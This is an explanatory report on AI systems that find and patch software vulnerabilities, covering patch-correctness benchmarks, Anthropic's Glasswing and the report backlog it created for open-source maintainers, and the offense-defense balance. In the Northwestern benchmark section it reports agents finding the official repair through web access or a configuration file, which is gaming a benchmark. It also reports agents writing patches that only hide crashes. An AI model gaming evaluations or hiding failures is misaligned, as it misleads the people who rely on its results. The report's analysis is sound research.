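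Trail of Bits published a re-analysis in September. It found prompts that forbade testing or told the agent to apply the wrong repair, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Trail of Bits also objected that the models had run at their default reasoning settings, not the highest. By its count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the exploit that the team had supplied, but it acknowledged that this figure is far too generous as a measure of repair, since blocking one exploit may leave others.

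Both sides had a stake in the dispute. The study launched 1Password's new security research group, and a finding that AI patches need expert oversight is useful publicity for a security company. Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a project to repair open-source software with AI, and the study criticised two of that project's patches. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits praised OpenAI's coding agent for doing in under a day what would have taken one of its own experts two to three weeks. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) adds that the study's three authors had all come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Hussain objects to the study's thin citations and to its description of comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review".

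The study is therefore a poor guide to how often AI patches work in general. It offers stronger evidence that models tend to close the path shown in the proof and miss a parallel path to the same flaw. That observation comes from reading the patches, and even flyingpenguin accepts it.

### Independent benchmarks

Two academic groups published larger tests in September and October 2026. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including the contest's top three systems, on 213 C and C++ flaws from 32 projects.

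Shen and colleagues first showed why older tests had made the agents look better than they were. On a collection of 300 public vulnerabilities, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3 percent of the supplied proofs. But about a quarter of the patches from the three agents they studied were nearly identical to the developers' published repairs, which suggests that the models had memorised them. To make memorisation less useful, they moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it.

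The other problem was that agents tended to patch where the program crashed. Codex changed a function named in the crash report in 81 percent of its patches, and still did so in 64 percent of its patches for bugs that the developers had fixed somewhere else.

A bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, shows the harm. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. Because of a mistake, the translator sometimes passed a function's arguments separately when the next stage expected a list. That stage then treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the translator, whereas the agent added a check at the point of the crash that refused anything that was not a list.

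The reported crash disappeared, but similar operations elsewhere could still crash. If the first argument was a list, the program treated the list's contents as the full set of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer. For those inputs, the patch removed the crash that could have led someone to the underlying mistake. An attack-and-patch loop that recognizes bugs only by crashes would be less likely to find the mistake in its next round than in its first.

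Shen and colleagues therefore ran each patch on many inputs that triggered the original flaw, and compared its behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a carefully checked repair. Each patch also had to pass the project's own tests.

| Agent | Stopped the supplied proof | Stopped all known proofs | Also behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
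| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

All 11 agents failed on 67 of the flaws, and letting them spend up to five times as much barely helped. However, Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose proper repair was not at the crash site, so the last column probably understates how often agents succeed on ordinary flaws.

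*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), from Northwestern University, covers 112 historical bugs in 84 projects and uses the tests that each project's developers wrote for their own repair. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest of three Claude models stopped about 90 percent of the crashes but passed the developers' tests for only about 61 percent of the bugs. By this measure, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong.

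One of the bugs was in PHP, a programming language for websites. One possible patch corrected the faulty logic, and another raised an error whenever the input looked unusual, which also blocked requests that PHP should handle. Both passed PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers had written for the repair distinguished them.

The Northwestern group also documented measurement errors. One agent with web access found the official repair within its first four actions, and another found the answer through a configuration file. One correct patch counted as a failure because the agent had written its own test, which clashed with the maintainers' test file. Telling agents how to build and test the C and C++ programs raised their success rate by 20 percentage points, so some of the apparent repair failures were due to poor instructions.

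The two benchmarks support 1Password's central finding that judging a patch by whether it stops the supplied exploit overstates success, but they don't support its 26 percent figure. The best agents in both benchmarks wrote correct patches about six times in ten, though the flaws and models were only partly comparable.

The Northwestern paper calls a patch that merely hides a crash "strictly worse than no fix at all". That is too strong if attackers are already using the one exploit the patch blocks, but it is fair when a maintainer closes the report and stops looking for the cause.

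### What each check catches

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely. Other checks each catch some of the mistakes.

The minimum test of a patch is to replay the input that originally proved the flaw and confirm that it no longer causes the failure. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) strengthens this test by also undoing the patch and confirming that the failure returns, which shows that the patch stopped it, not some accident of the test. The system in that paper patched 23 findings, and all the patches passed. The paper does not claim that they are correct, because the check covers only one input and cannot show whether another would still trigger the failure.

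Testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw catches many incomplete repairs. In Shen and colleagues' results, Codex's patches stopped the supplied proof for 207 flaws but all known proofs for only 174. A fuzzer that explored inputs near the known proof found a median of 33 more proofs in ten minutes, while an ordinary fuzzer found four.

But extra proofs reveal little about changed behaviour. Codex failed on 87 of the 213 flaws, judging from the percentages. The proofs alone exposed 25 of these failures, the behaviour tests alone exposed 48, and both exposed the other 14. A system that checked patches only with proofs would therefore have accepted 48 wrong patches and rejected 39.

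Fuzzing the patched program is a different test, because it can find a way around the patch or a crash in the new code. The contest provides almost no evidence of how well this works. Of the five finalists whose figures appear above, the two that fuzzed their patched programs had the highest and the lowest accuracy, and the one with the lowest fuzzed only briefly. Even a long run would miss an image with the wrong colours, since the program doesn't crash.

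Detecting changed behaviour requires some record of what the program should do. Shen and colleagues got good results by comparing the patched program with a correct repair, but nobody has a correct repair for a newly discovered flaw. Maintainers can compare the program before and after the patch on harmless inputs, though some differences may be intended. If they know the correct behaviour, they can also write a new test for the repair, as PHP's maintainers did.

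*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) shows how little two methods of checking patches may overlap. In one set of 877 patches, a broader set of tests and a comparison of behaviour both flagged the same 45. The tests alone flagged another 23, and the comparison alone flagged another 215. People had assessed only a sample of the patches that the comparison flagged, so some of those 215 may have differed in harmless ways. The 594 patches that neither method flagged were not necessarily correct.

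Stricter filters can also discard good patches. PATCH-SIM, an automatic filter, is based on the assumption that a correct patch will mostly preserve the steps a program takes on tests it already passed. In a later reassessment, it rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches but also three of ten correct ones. Losing correct patches can outweigh the benefit of removing wrong ones. Across ten repair tools, PATCH-SIM reduced the number of correct first choices from 176 to 127, while a newer filter, PRISM, raised it to 185.

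A language model can check a patch for mistakes that no test covers, and three of the contest's finalists used one this way. Such reviews can be unreliable. In the 1Password study, the graders caught fewer than a tenth of the patches that repeated the Linux mistake, although this test was unusually hard because their reference answer contained the same mistake. A model reviewing another model's patch may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model that wrote it. Anthropic, which made one of the two models, told 1Password that checks should run the code instead of only inspecting it, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now.

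Expert reviewers can ask why the program failed and whether the patch addresses that cause, but they are slow. The two agents' patches cost Zhang and colleagues about $341 in model fees, and checking them by hand took two person-weeks. Reviewers who work independently also often disagree, although a shared list of what the repair must achieve helps. Wheeler quotes the 1Password paper's further objection that judging a difficult patch often takes as much understanding as writing a correct one. If so, automation saves experts little time on the flaws where its patches are least reliable.

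None of these studies measured how often human-written patches are wrong under the same conditions. The Linux maintainers' first repair contained a mistake, and Shen and colleagues found that commits labelled as security fixes do not always remove the cause of the vulnerability. In another case that flyingpenguin describes, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one of their own that let a visitor crash the server.

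## From contests to deployed software, 2016 to 2026

In the contests, a patch only had to satisfy the organisers, but in ordinary software it protects nobody until the project's maintainers accept and release it and users install it. Since 2016, companies have automated much of the search for flaws and some of the repair. People still have to do the remaining work, and a backlog has built up.

### The first deployments

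Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016, and the AI Cyber Challenge later adopted its harness format. The service builds each project, runs the fuzzers, groups similar crashes and reports them privately to contacts the project has named in advance. It therefore doesn't have to search for the right developer, a task that took much of the Carnegie Mellon group's time in Debian. After a fix, the service runs the crashing input again to check whether the failure is gone. People have written most of the harnesses and fixes.

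Repair tools reached industry soon afterwards. In 2018 Facebook described SapFix, which wrote small fixes for crashes that the company's automatic testing tool had found in its apps. An engineer had to approve each fix before it was added to the code.

Google's Big Sleep uses a language model to read code and look for flaws, as a human researcher would. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025, Google said that the agent found and reproduced flaws without help, but that an expert checked each report before it went out.

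Some recipients of those reports were unhappy. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes a complaint from FFmpeg, a project that maintains widely used video software. Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in FFmpeg's code for displaying a 30-year-old computer game. FFmpeg's developers patched it, then publicly asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search hobbyists' code with AI and expect volunteers to fix the flaws. They wanted Google to send patches.

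Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025. The tool finds the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it, and a second model looks for unintended changes. By then it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the projects' maintainers then reviewed it as they would any contribution. The real flaws that systems found in the AI Cyber Challenge had needed similar checks by engineers and maintainers.

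### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. It had kept the model from the public because of the risk of misuse. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

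Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that it did not control. The model searches the code and estimates the severity of each candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists before anyone writes to the maintainers. The maintainers decide whether to accept the finding, and they write or approve the patch. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to skip the outside review and send them all the candidate flaws.

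The totals below come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Openwall (2026), which runs a security mailing list, preserved the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones. The last row is calculated.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
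| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23, so the unpatched backlog roughly tripled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

That projection is too pessimistic in some ways, since many of these findings may never need a security patch and some maintainers fix flaws without telling anyone. But the weekly count of new reports is probably too low. Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November total, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so maintainers had received more reports than the table shows.

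Most of the candidates appear to be real bugs. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent, though they prioritized flaws that looked serious, so the rate could differ for the rest. Severity is harder for the model to judge. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that, among ledger entries both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Sorting reports by Claude's rating would therefore put many minor flaws near the front of a maintainer's queue.

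### What "217 fixed" means

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Glasswing since its launch. In his November review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 flaws marked fixed and called the result a "staggering failure".

The count comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which is separate from the dashboard totals. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the report that reveals nothing about the flaw. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it. Anthropic normally keeps details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, and an entry shows which project it concerns only when that window closes.

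Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's full breakdown of the ledger on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

More than 30,000 of the 37,966 candidates were not in the ledger, so 217 divided by the total mostly reflects how few candidates people had checked and reported.

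The ledger also undercounts fixes. It marked 217 entries as fixed, while the dashboard listed 629 patches on the same day. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 patches and the dashboard 421. Anthropic has not explained the gap, but the disclosure window is a likely cause, because a maintainer might release a patch weeks before the ledger can name the project. The other 400 or so patches are probably among the 4,866 entries marked as reported, since those and the fixed entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports.

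This weakens VulnCheck's claim that repair had stalled. Between the September and November reviews, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, but the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck itself had found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That is twice the number marked fixed in the ledger.

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, so an entry without a fix does not mean that they ignored the report. More than half of the 4,866 open entries had become open since September, which left many maintainers little time to act. Others may have fixed the flaw quietly, or decided that it was real but could not harm anyone in practice.

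Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600, which mainly shows that Claude reported the same bugs repeatedly and that Anthropic was slow to notice. Anthropic counts a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of its own, and withdraws entries that match an issue someone else already knew about. Garrity also takes the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The September review is better evidence for that worry, because it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

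Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before the article appeared on 11 November. The closest thing to a reply is its May update, which gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some patches had gone uncounted, and the reports were adding to the load on an "already-overloaded security ecosystem". The first reason no longer applies to the May reports, whose 90 days ended in August. The third has become more important, and Anthropic had already acknowledged that several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

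So the ledger exaggerates how little maintainers have fixed, but the dashboard's more generous figures still show finding far ahead of fixing. (Whether the programme has made attacks rarer is a separate question.)

### One report, from suspicion to update

Claude might take minutes or hours to find a minor memory flaw in curl, the data-transfer software that also appeared in the AI Cyber Challenge. Unless curl's maintainers have asked for unchecked reports, the finding then waits for an outside firm to check it. As of 2 November, at least 28,000 candidate flaws had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer.

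The firm's staff reproduce the crash, decide whether it matters, look for an existing fix and write a report. The report may then wait again. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Duplicates account for part of the difference, and Anthropic attributes part of it to limited capacity.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project's seven-member security team handled vulnerability reports. Someone usually answered within an hour. Several members then tried to reproduce the problem and work out whether an attacker could use it, which took anywhere from hours to days. They also had to recognise when different people had reported the same flaw, which had become common because many people ran the same tools.

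If the flaw is real, the team agrees on a severity and writes a first patch, partly to check that it has understood the problem. For a minor flaw, the patch would go into curl's public code without any mention of security, so that it could get ordinary testing before the next release. The team held back patches for serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release, to give attackers less time to study them. (Since October 2026, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in the open.)

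curl normally makes a release every eight weeks, so a finished patch might wait up to 56 days. About a week before publication, the team privately warned the people who package curl for Linux and similar systems. They then had to prepare their own updates, and users had to install them. curl also runs inside fridges and spacecraft, where updating may be slow or impossible.

The longest waits in this example don't necessarily come from the hardest technical work. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing a report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Better reports take longer to assess because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Anthropic says that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, though that average can include only bugs that maintainers have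 already patched. The contest systems' 45 minutes covered writing a patch, which for curl is often one of the shorter steps.

An automatic patch writer would therefore save the curl team less time than one might expect. It would help more if it also supplied a short, reliable argument that the flaw is real and the patch is correct, because the team spends its time checking both.

### From false reports to too many true ones

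Maintainers first complained about machine-written reports because the reports were false. The curl project received reports of functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. Someone still had to check each one, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to submit false ones. In March, HackerOne, which runs such reward schemes, paused its programme for open-source software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HackerOne blamed a shift in the balance between discoveries and maintainers' ability to deal with them.

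Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that by October the false reports to curl had been practically gone since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent. These reports were usually accurate and often included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts for a human reporter. But they ran to hundreds of lines, repeated themselves and often confused an ordinary bug with a vulnerability, a mistake people make too.

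Outside review had meanwhile become a bottleneck for Anthropic. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, which shifts the review work to their maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws.

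Early results looked good. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Pogorelec also reports that Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a project whose encryption software protects much of the web, said Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. Arapov especially valued reports with a real exploit, because an engineer could verify them right away.

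curl's experience was less happy. On 5 November the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck's review cited an earlier stage of this work, when the team had rejected 19 of the 34 reports then public and was still assessing the rest. In the final count, 11 percent of the reports described vulnerabilities, which is below curl's average for 2026. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, so Stenberg considers them high-quality bug reports that were far too readily labeled as security problems.

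The two results can be partly reconciled. The testers examined findings that the scanner had rated serious, whereas it had rated 44 of its 45 findings in curl as low. curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, and its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for counting a bug as even a minor vulnerability. They know better than an outside tester how people use the software, and they noticed that no user had ever run into the bugs the scanner found.

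The completely wrong report had the correct behaviour backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described, which shows the risk of removing maintainers from the loop. A few of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often the team had to work through a long report and write the fix itself. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the 41 problems were still open, and the team had not started on a further 23 ordinary bugs reported with them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

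An empty queue may not stay empty for long either, because a new model or a different way of directing it can produce more reports, even on code that the previous search seemed to have exhausted. On 24 August, Stenberg had reported that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's scanner could find anything more in curl. AISLE, a security company, then ran its own AI system on the code. According to the company's account, Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), it sent 29 reports by the next day, and six became published vulnerabilities. AISLE sells such a system and had reason to advertise the comparison, but Stenberg had posted the empty results before AISLE's findings arrived. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's own scanner produced the 45 reports.

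### Adding people to the repair side

OpenAI's Project Daybreak provides a scanning tool, Codex Security, for organisations and help for open-source maintainers. Codex Security looks for flaws, tests whether an attacker could reach them, writes patches and checks the results. People choose which findings to pursue and which changes to apply. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the tool scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, that reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that software had classified over 500,000 as fixed.

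These figures are far larger than Glasswing's, but OpenAI gave no total number of findings to compare them with. The half-million also depends on an automatic judgment, and a flaw may stop appearing in a scan because someone deleted or moved the code rather than repaired it. The 70,000 is better evidence of repair because people confirmed those fixes, although a person can still confirm an incorrect patch.

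Daybreak's open-source programme, Patch the Planet, hires engineers from Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the AI Cyber Challenge, to screen the queue of findings before it reaches maintainers. The engineers reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity and develop a patch with the project, and maintainers decide which patches to accept. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reviewed every security issue by hand because the models still produced many false positives. In the first week, Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 sets of proposed changes and 51 public issues.

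This helps a maintainer more than 45 unchecked reports would, but it takes a lot of work. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the opening effort. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered even more strictly, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

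Large companies can fix many more vulnerabilities in their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that Microsoft expected its number of new patches to keep growing for some time, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Anthropic's commercial scanner patched over 2,100 in its first three weeks. SecurityWeek notes that a person must approve each of that scanner's fixes before deployment.

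Anthropic did not say how many companies made the customers' 2,100 patches or how serious the flaws were, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 629 patches from Glasswing's open-source scans. Still, the customers' patches show that human approval need not limit repair to a few dozen patches a week. Anthropic says the customers were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

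Most open-source projects have few developers. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. If a project's developers can assess ten reports a week and a model produces a hundred, 90 more go unassessed each week. Making the model ten times faster would not lead to more repairs, but adding a second team of reviewers might double them.

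Outside the contests, a maintainer's judgment is often the slowest step in an attack-and-patch loop and so limits its speed. Where a company has enough engineers, the slowest step may instead be getting customers to install the update, since they can postpone it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but Anthropic warns that a release does not guarantee that many users have installed the fix.

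## Who gains when both attack and repair are automated

Whether a patch makes anyone safer depends partly on what attackers do in the meantime. They can search the same code with similar tools and study a patch to learn what it fixes. The offense-defense balance describes how much easier or cheaper it is to attack systems than to protect them. Researchers have argued for two decades about how searching for flaws affects this balance.

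### Rescorla's challenge

Schneier on Security's *Debating Full Disclosure* gives the usual argument for finding and publishing flaws, which is that attackers can discover them on their own and companies don't spend money fixing flaws that stay secret.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper presented in 2004 and published in 2005, questioned whether this helps at all. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the software's maker publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no break-ins. But with probability *p*, an attacker finds the flaw independently and uses it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until it becomes public anyway and C_pub follows. Reporting the flaw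 lowers the expected cost only if:

*p* × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If break-ins after publication would cost $10 million and secret ones $2.5 million, *p* has to exceed 80 percent.

Rescorla estimated *p* from the rate at which people found flaws. A falling rate would suggest that searchers were using up a limited stock, so someone else would probably find any given flaw before long. A constant rate would suggest a stock so large that two people would almost never find the same flaw. Rescorla found no significant decline in four operating system versions, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

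Pooling all 1,391 flaws gave the result most favourable to disclosure, in which half the flaws are found within about three years. (The paper gives both 2.5 and 3.5 years, and its fitted curve implies 2.8.) Even with that result, keeping a flaw secret postpones the damage, and economists discount later costs. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12 percent more damage than publication, and at 12 percent a year the threshold rises to 52 percent.

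Rescorla deliberately chose assumptions that favoured disclosure, such as that patches never introduce new flaws, which makes the failure to find a decline in the rate of discovery more striking. But that failure is weak evidence that there was no decline, especially as two of the four systems had only 39 and 51 flaws. Rescorla also had no measure of search effort, and the rate would stay the same if flaws became twice as hard to find while twice as many people looked for them.

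### Whether old code runs out of flaws

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. Rescorla's database often omitted the older versions that a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter instead used the project's full change history to find when each of 140 flaws had entered the code.

Of those flaws, 87 were already present when the study period began in 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5 years to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But the decline was slow, and the median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to surface. The best-fitting model put the share found by the end at 68 percent, which leaves about 40 undiscovered, with a new one turning up about every six weeks.

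Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers had prioritized security for years, so other projects may improve more slowly. The study also had no measure of effort. It is still better evidence than Rescorla's because the dates are more reliable and the trend is clear.

New code in later versions introduced the other 53 flaws in the study. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable with age, but recent developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. To reduce the total number of flaws, an automated search therefore has to remove them faster than developers add them.

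### How often two searchers find the same flaw

When Rescorla presented the argument, a critic on a cryptography mailing list objected that different people are, in practice, likely to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and hadn't been studied enough. In 2017, two teams published estimates of how often different people find the same bugs.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL and found that 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's fuzzing system generated automatically. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the repeat discoveries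 came within a month of the original report.

The RAND Corporation studied about 200 zero-days and their exploits. According to CyberScoop, other people had discovered 0.87 percent of a stockpile after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. RAND's summary, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), gives their average life as 6.9 years. An attacker who held 20 zero-days would have about a 31 percent chance of keeping all of them secret for a year.

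The two estimates differ partly because they describe different flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported for repair, often in software where rewards attract many searchers. RAND studied flaws that someone had stockpiled for use. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that RAND's collection was small and perhaps unusual. It also notes that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about foreign agencies finding them in secret.

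Neither figure is exactly Rescorla's *p*, but both are low enough to make that argument uncomfortable. If *p* were 12.7 percent, reporting a flaw would be worthwhile only if secret break-ins caused about seven times the losses of those that follow publication. The RAND team's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* give two reasons a low rate could favour secrecy. Flaws may be so plentiful that fixing one gives little protection, or so hard to find that nobody else is likely to find this one. The slides add that even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much risk for a government to accept.

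### Twenty flaws

Suppose an attacker knows of 20 flaws in a company's software, and the company, searching independently, has fixed 90 percent of all the software's flaws. The chance that it has fixed each of the attacker's flaws is 0.9, so the chance that it has fixed all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. On average two remain, and the attacker may need only one. The company would have to fix 96.6 percent of all flaws to have an even chance of fixing the attacker's 20, and 99.7 percent to have a 95 percent chance.

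This changes if both sides search with similar models. Some of the attacker's 20 flaws will then be ones that the company's model also found and that the company has fixed. Suppose the company still has a 90 percent chance of having fixed each of the others:

| Attacker's flaws that both models find | Chance that all 20 are closed | Average number still open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
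| 18 | 81% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

Overlap between the flaws each side finds protects the company only if it installs patches before the attacker strikes. If both sides run the same model on the same day, the attacker can strike as soon as an exploit works, while the company still has to produce a patch and get it installed. An attacker can also avoid the overlap by using a different model, or by searching the software after the company has patched it. The 20 flaws would then be ones the company had missed, so the 90 percent would not protect it.

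There is little evidence on how often different AI systems find the same vulnerabilities. According to what appears to be OpenAI's account, quoted in a Hacker News thread, Codex Security independently identified code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities that maintainers later fixed in dnsmasq, a network program found in many home routers. In curl, by contrast, AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had found none. Two examples from companies with tools to promote cannot establish a rate of overlap, but they suggest that it varies widely between projects.

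Overlap also affects Rescorla's argument. If any capable model would find a given flaw, *p* is close to 1, and keeping the flaw secret protects users only briefly.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled attacks through undiscovered software flaws as a contest whose outcome depends on how much each side invests. In their model, when both sides increase their investment, the attacker benefits if investment is low and the defender benefits once it is high enough.

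Suppose a program has 50 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 12.5 | over 99.9% |
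| 90% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

If there are 50 flaws and each side finds 1 percent of them, the attacker often has nothing to use. If each side finds half, the attacker knows of 25 flaws, and the defender has missed about half of those. When both find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already fixed almost everything the attacker knows about.

The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once both sides find more than half of all flaws, but the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw barely changes until both find well over 90 percent. A company could therefore make great progress for a long time without seeing fewer successful attacks, especially if its attackers need only one way in.

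The example also assumes that the program gains no new flaws and that every repair works. A defender who finds 99 percent of the flaws but correctly repairs only 80 percent of those has closed about 79 percent of the total. If developers keep adding code, some flaws will always be too new for the defender to have found. The model gives good reason to expect that more searching can eventually help defenders, but it cannot show that any real program is near that point.

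### What a patch gives away

Publishing a patch starts a race between attackers and users. On 17 November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits, much as Brumley and colleagues had done in 2008. The discovery shows that someone has built such a tool, but not how often its exploits work or how many people have used it.

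Developing exploits faster helps attackers because users take time to update. Suppose a million machines run a program, and each week half of the machines still unpatched install the fix. RAND found that developing an exploit took a median of 22 days. An attacker who took that long after the patch appeared would find about 113,000 machines still unpatched. An attacker who took one day would find about 906,000, eight times as many. To reduce that number to 113,000, the program's maker would have to get 89 percent of machines updated on the first day.

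Makers can shorten this delay with automatic updating, which Rescorla thought would lower C_pub and so strengthen the case for reporting flaws. But automatic updating cannot reach devices that nobody updates, and some organisations test each update before installing it because a faulty one could stop their work.

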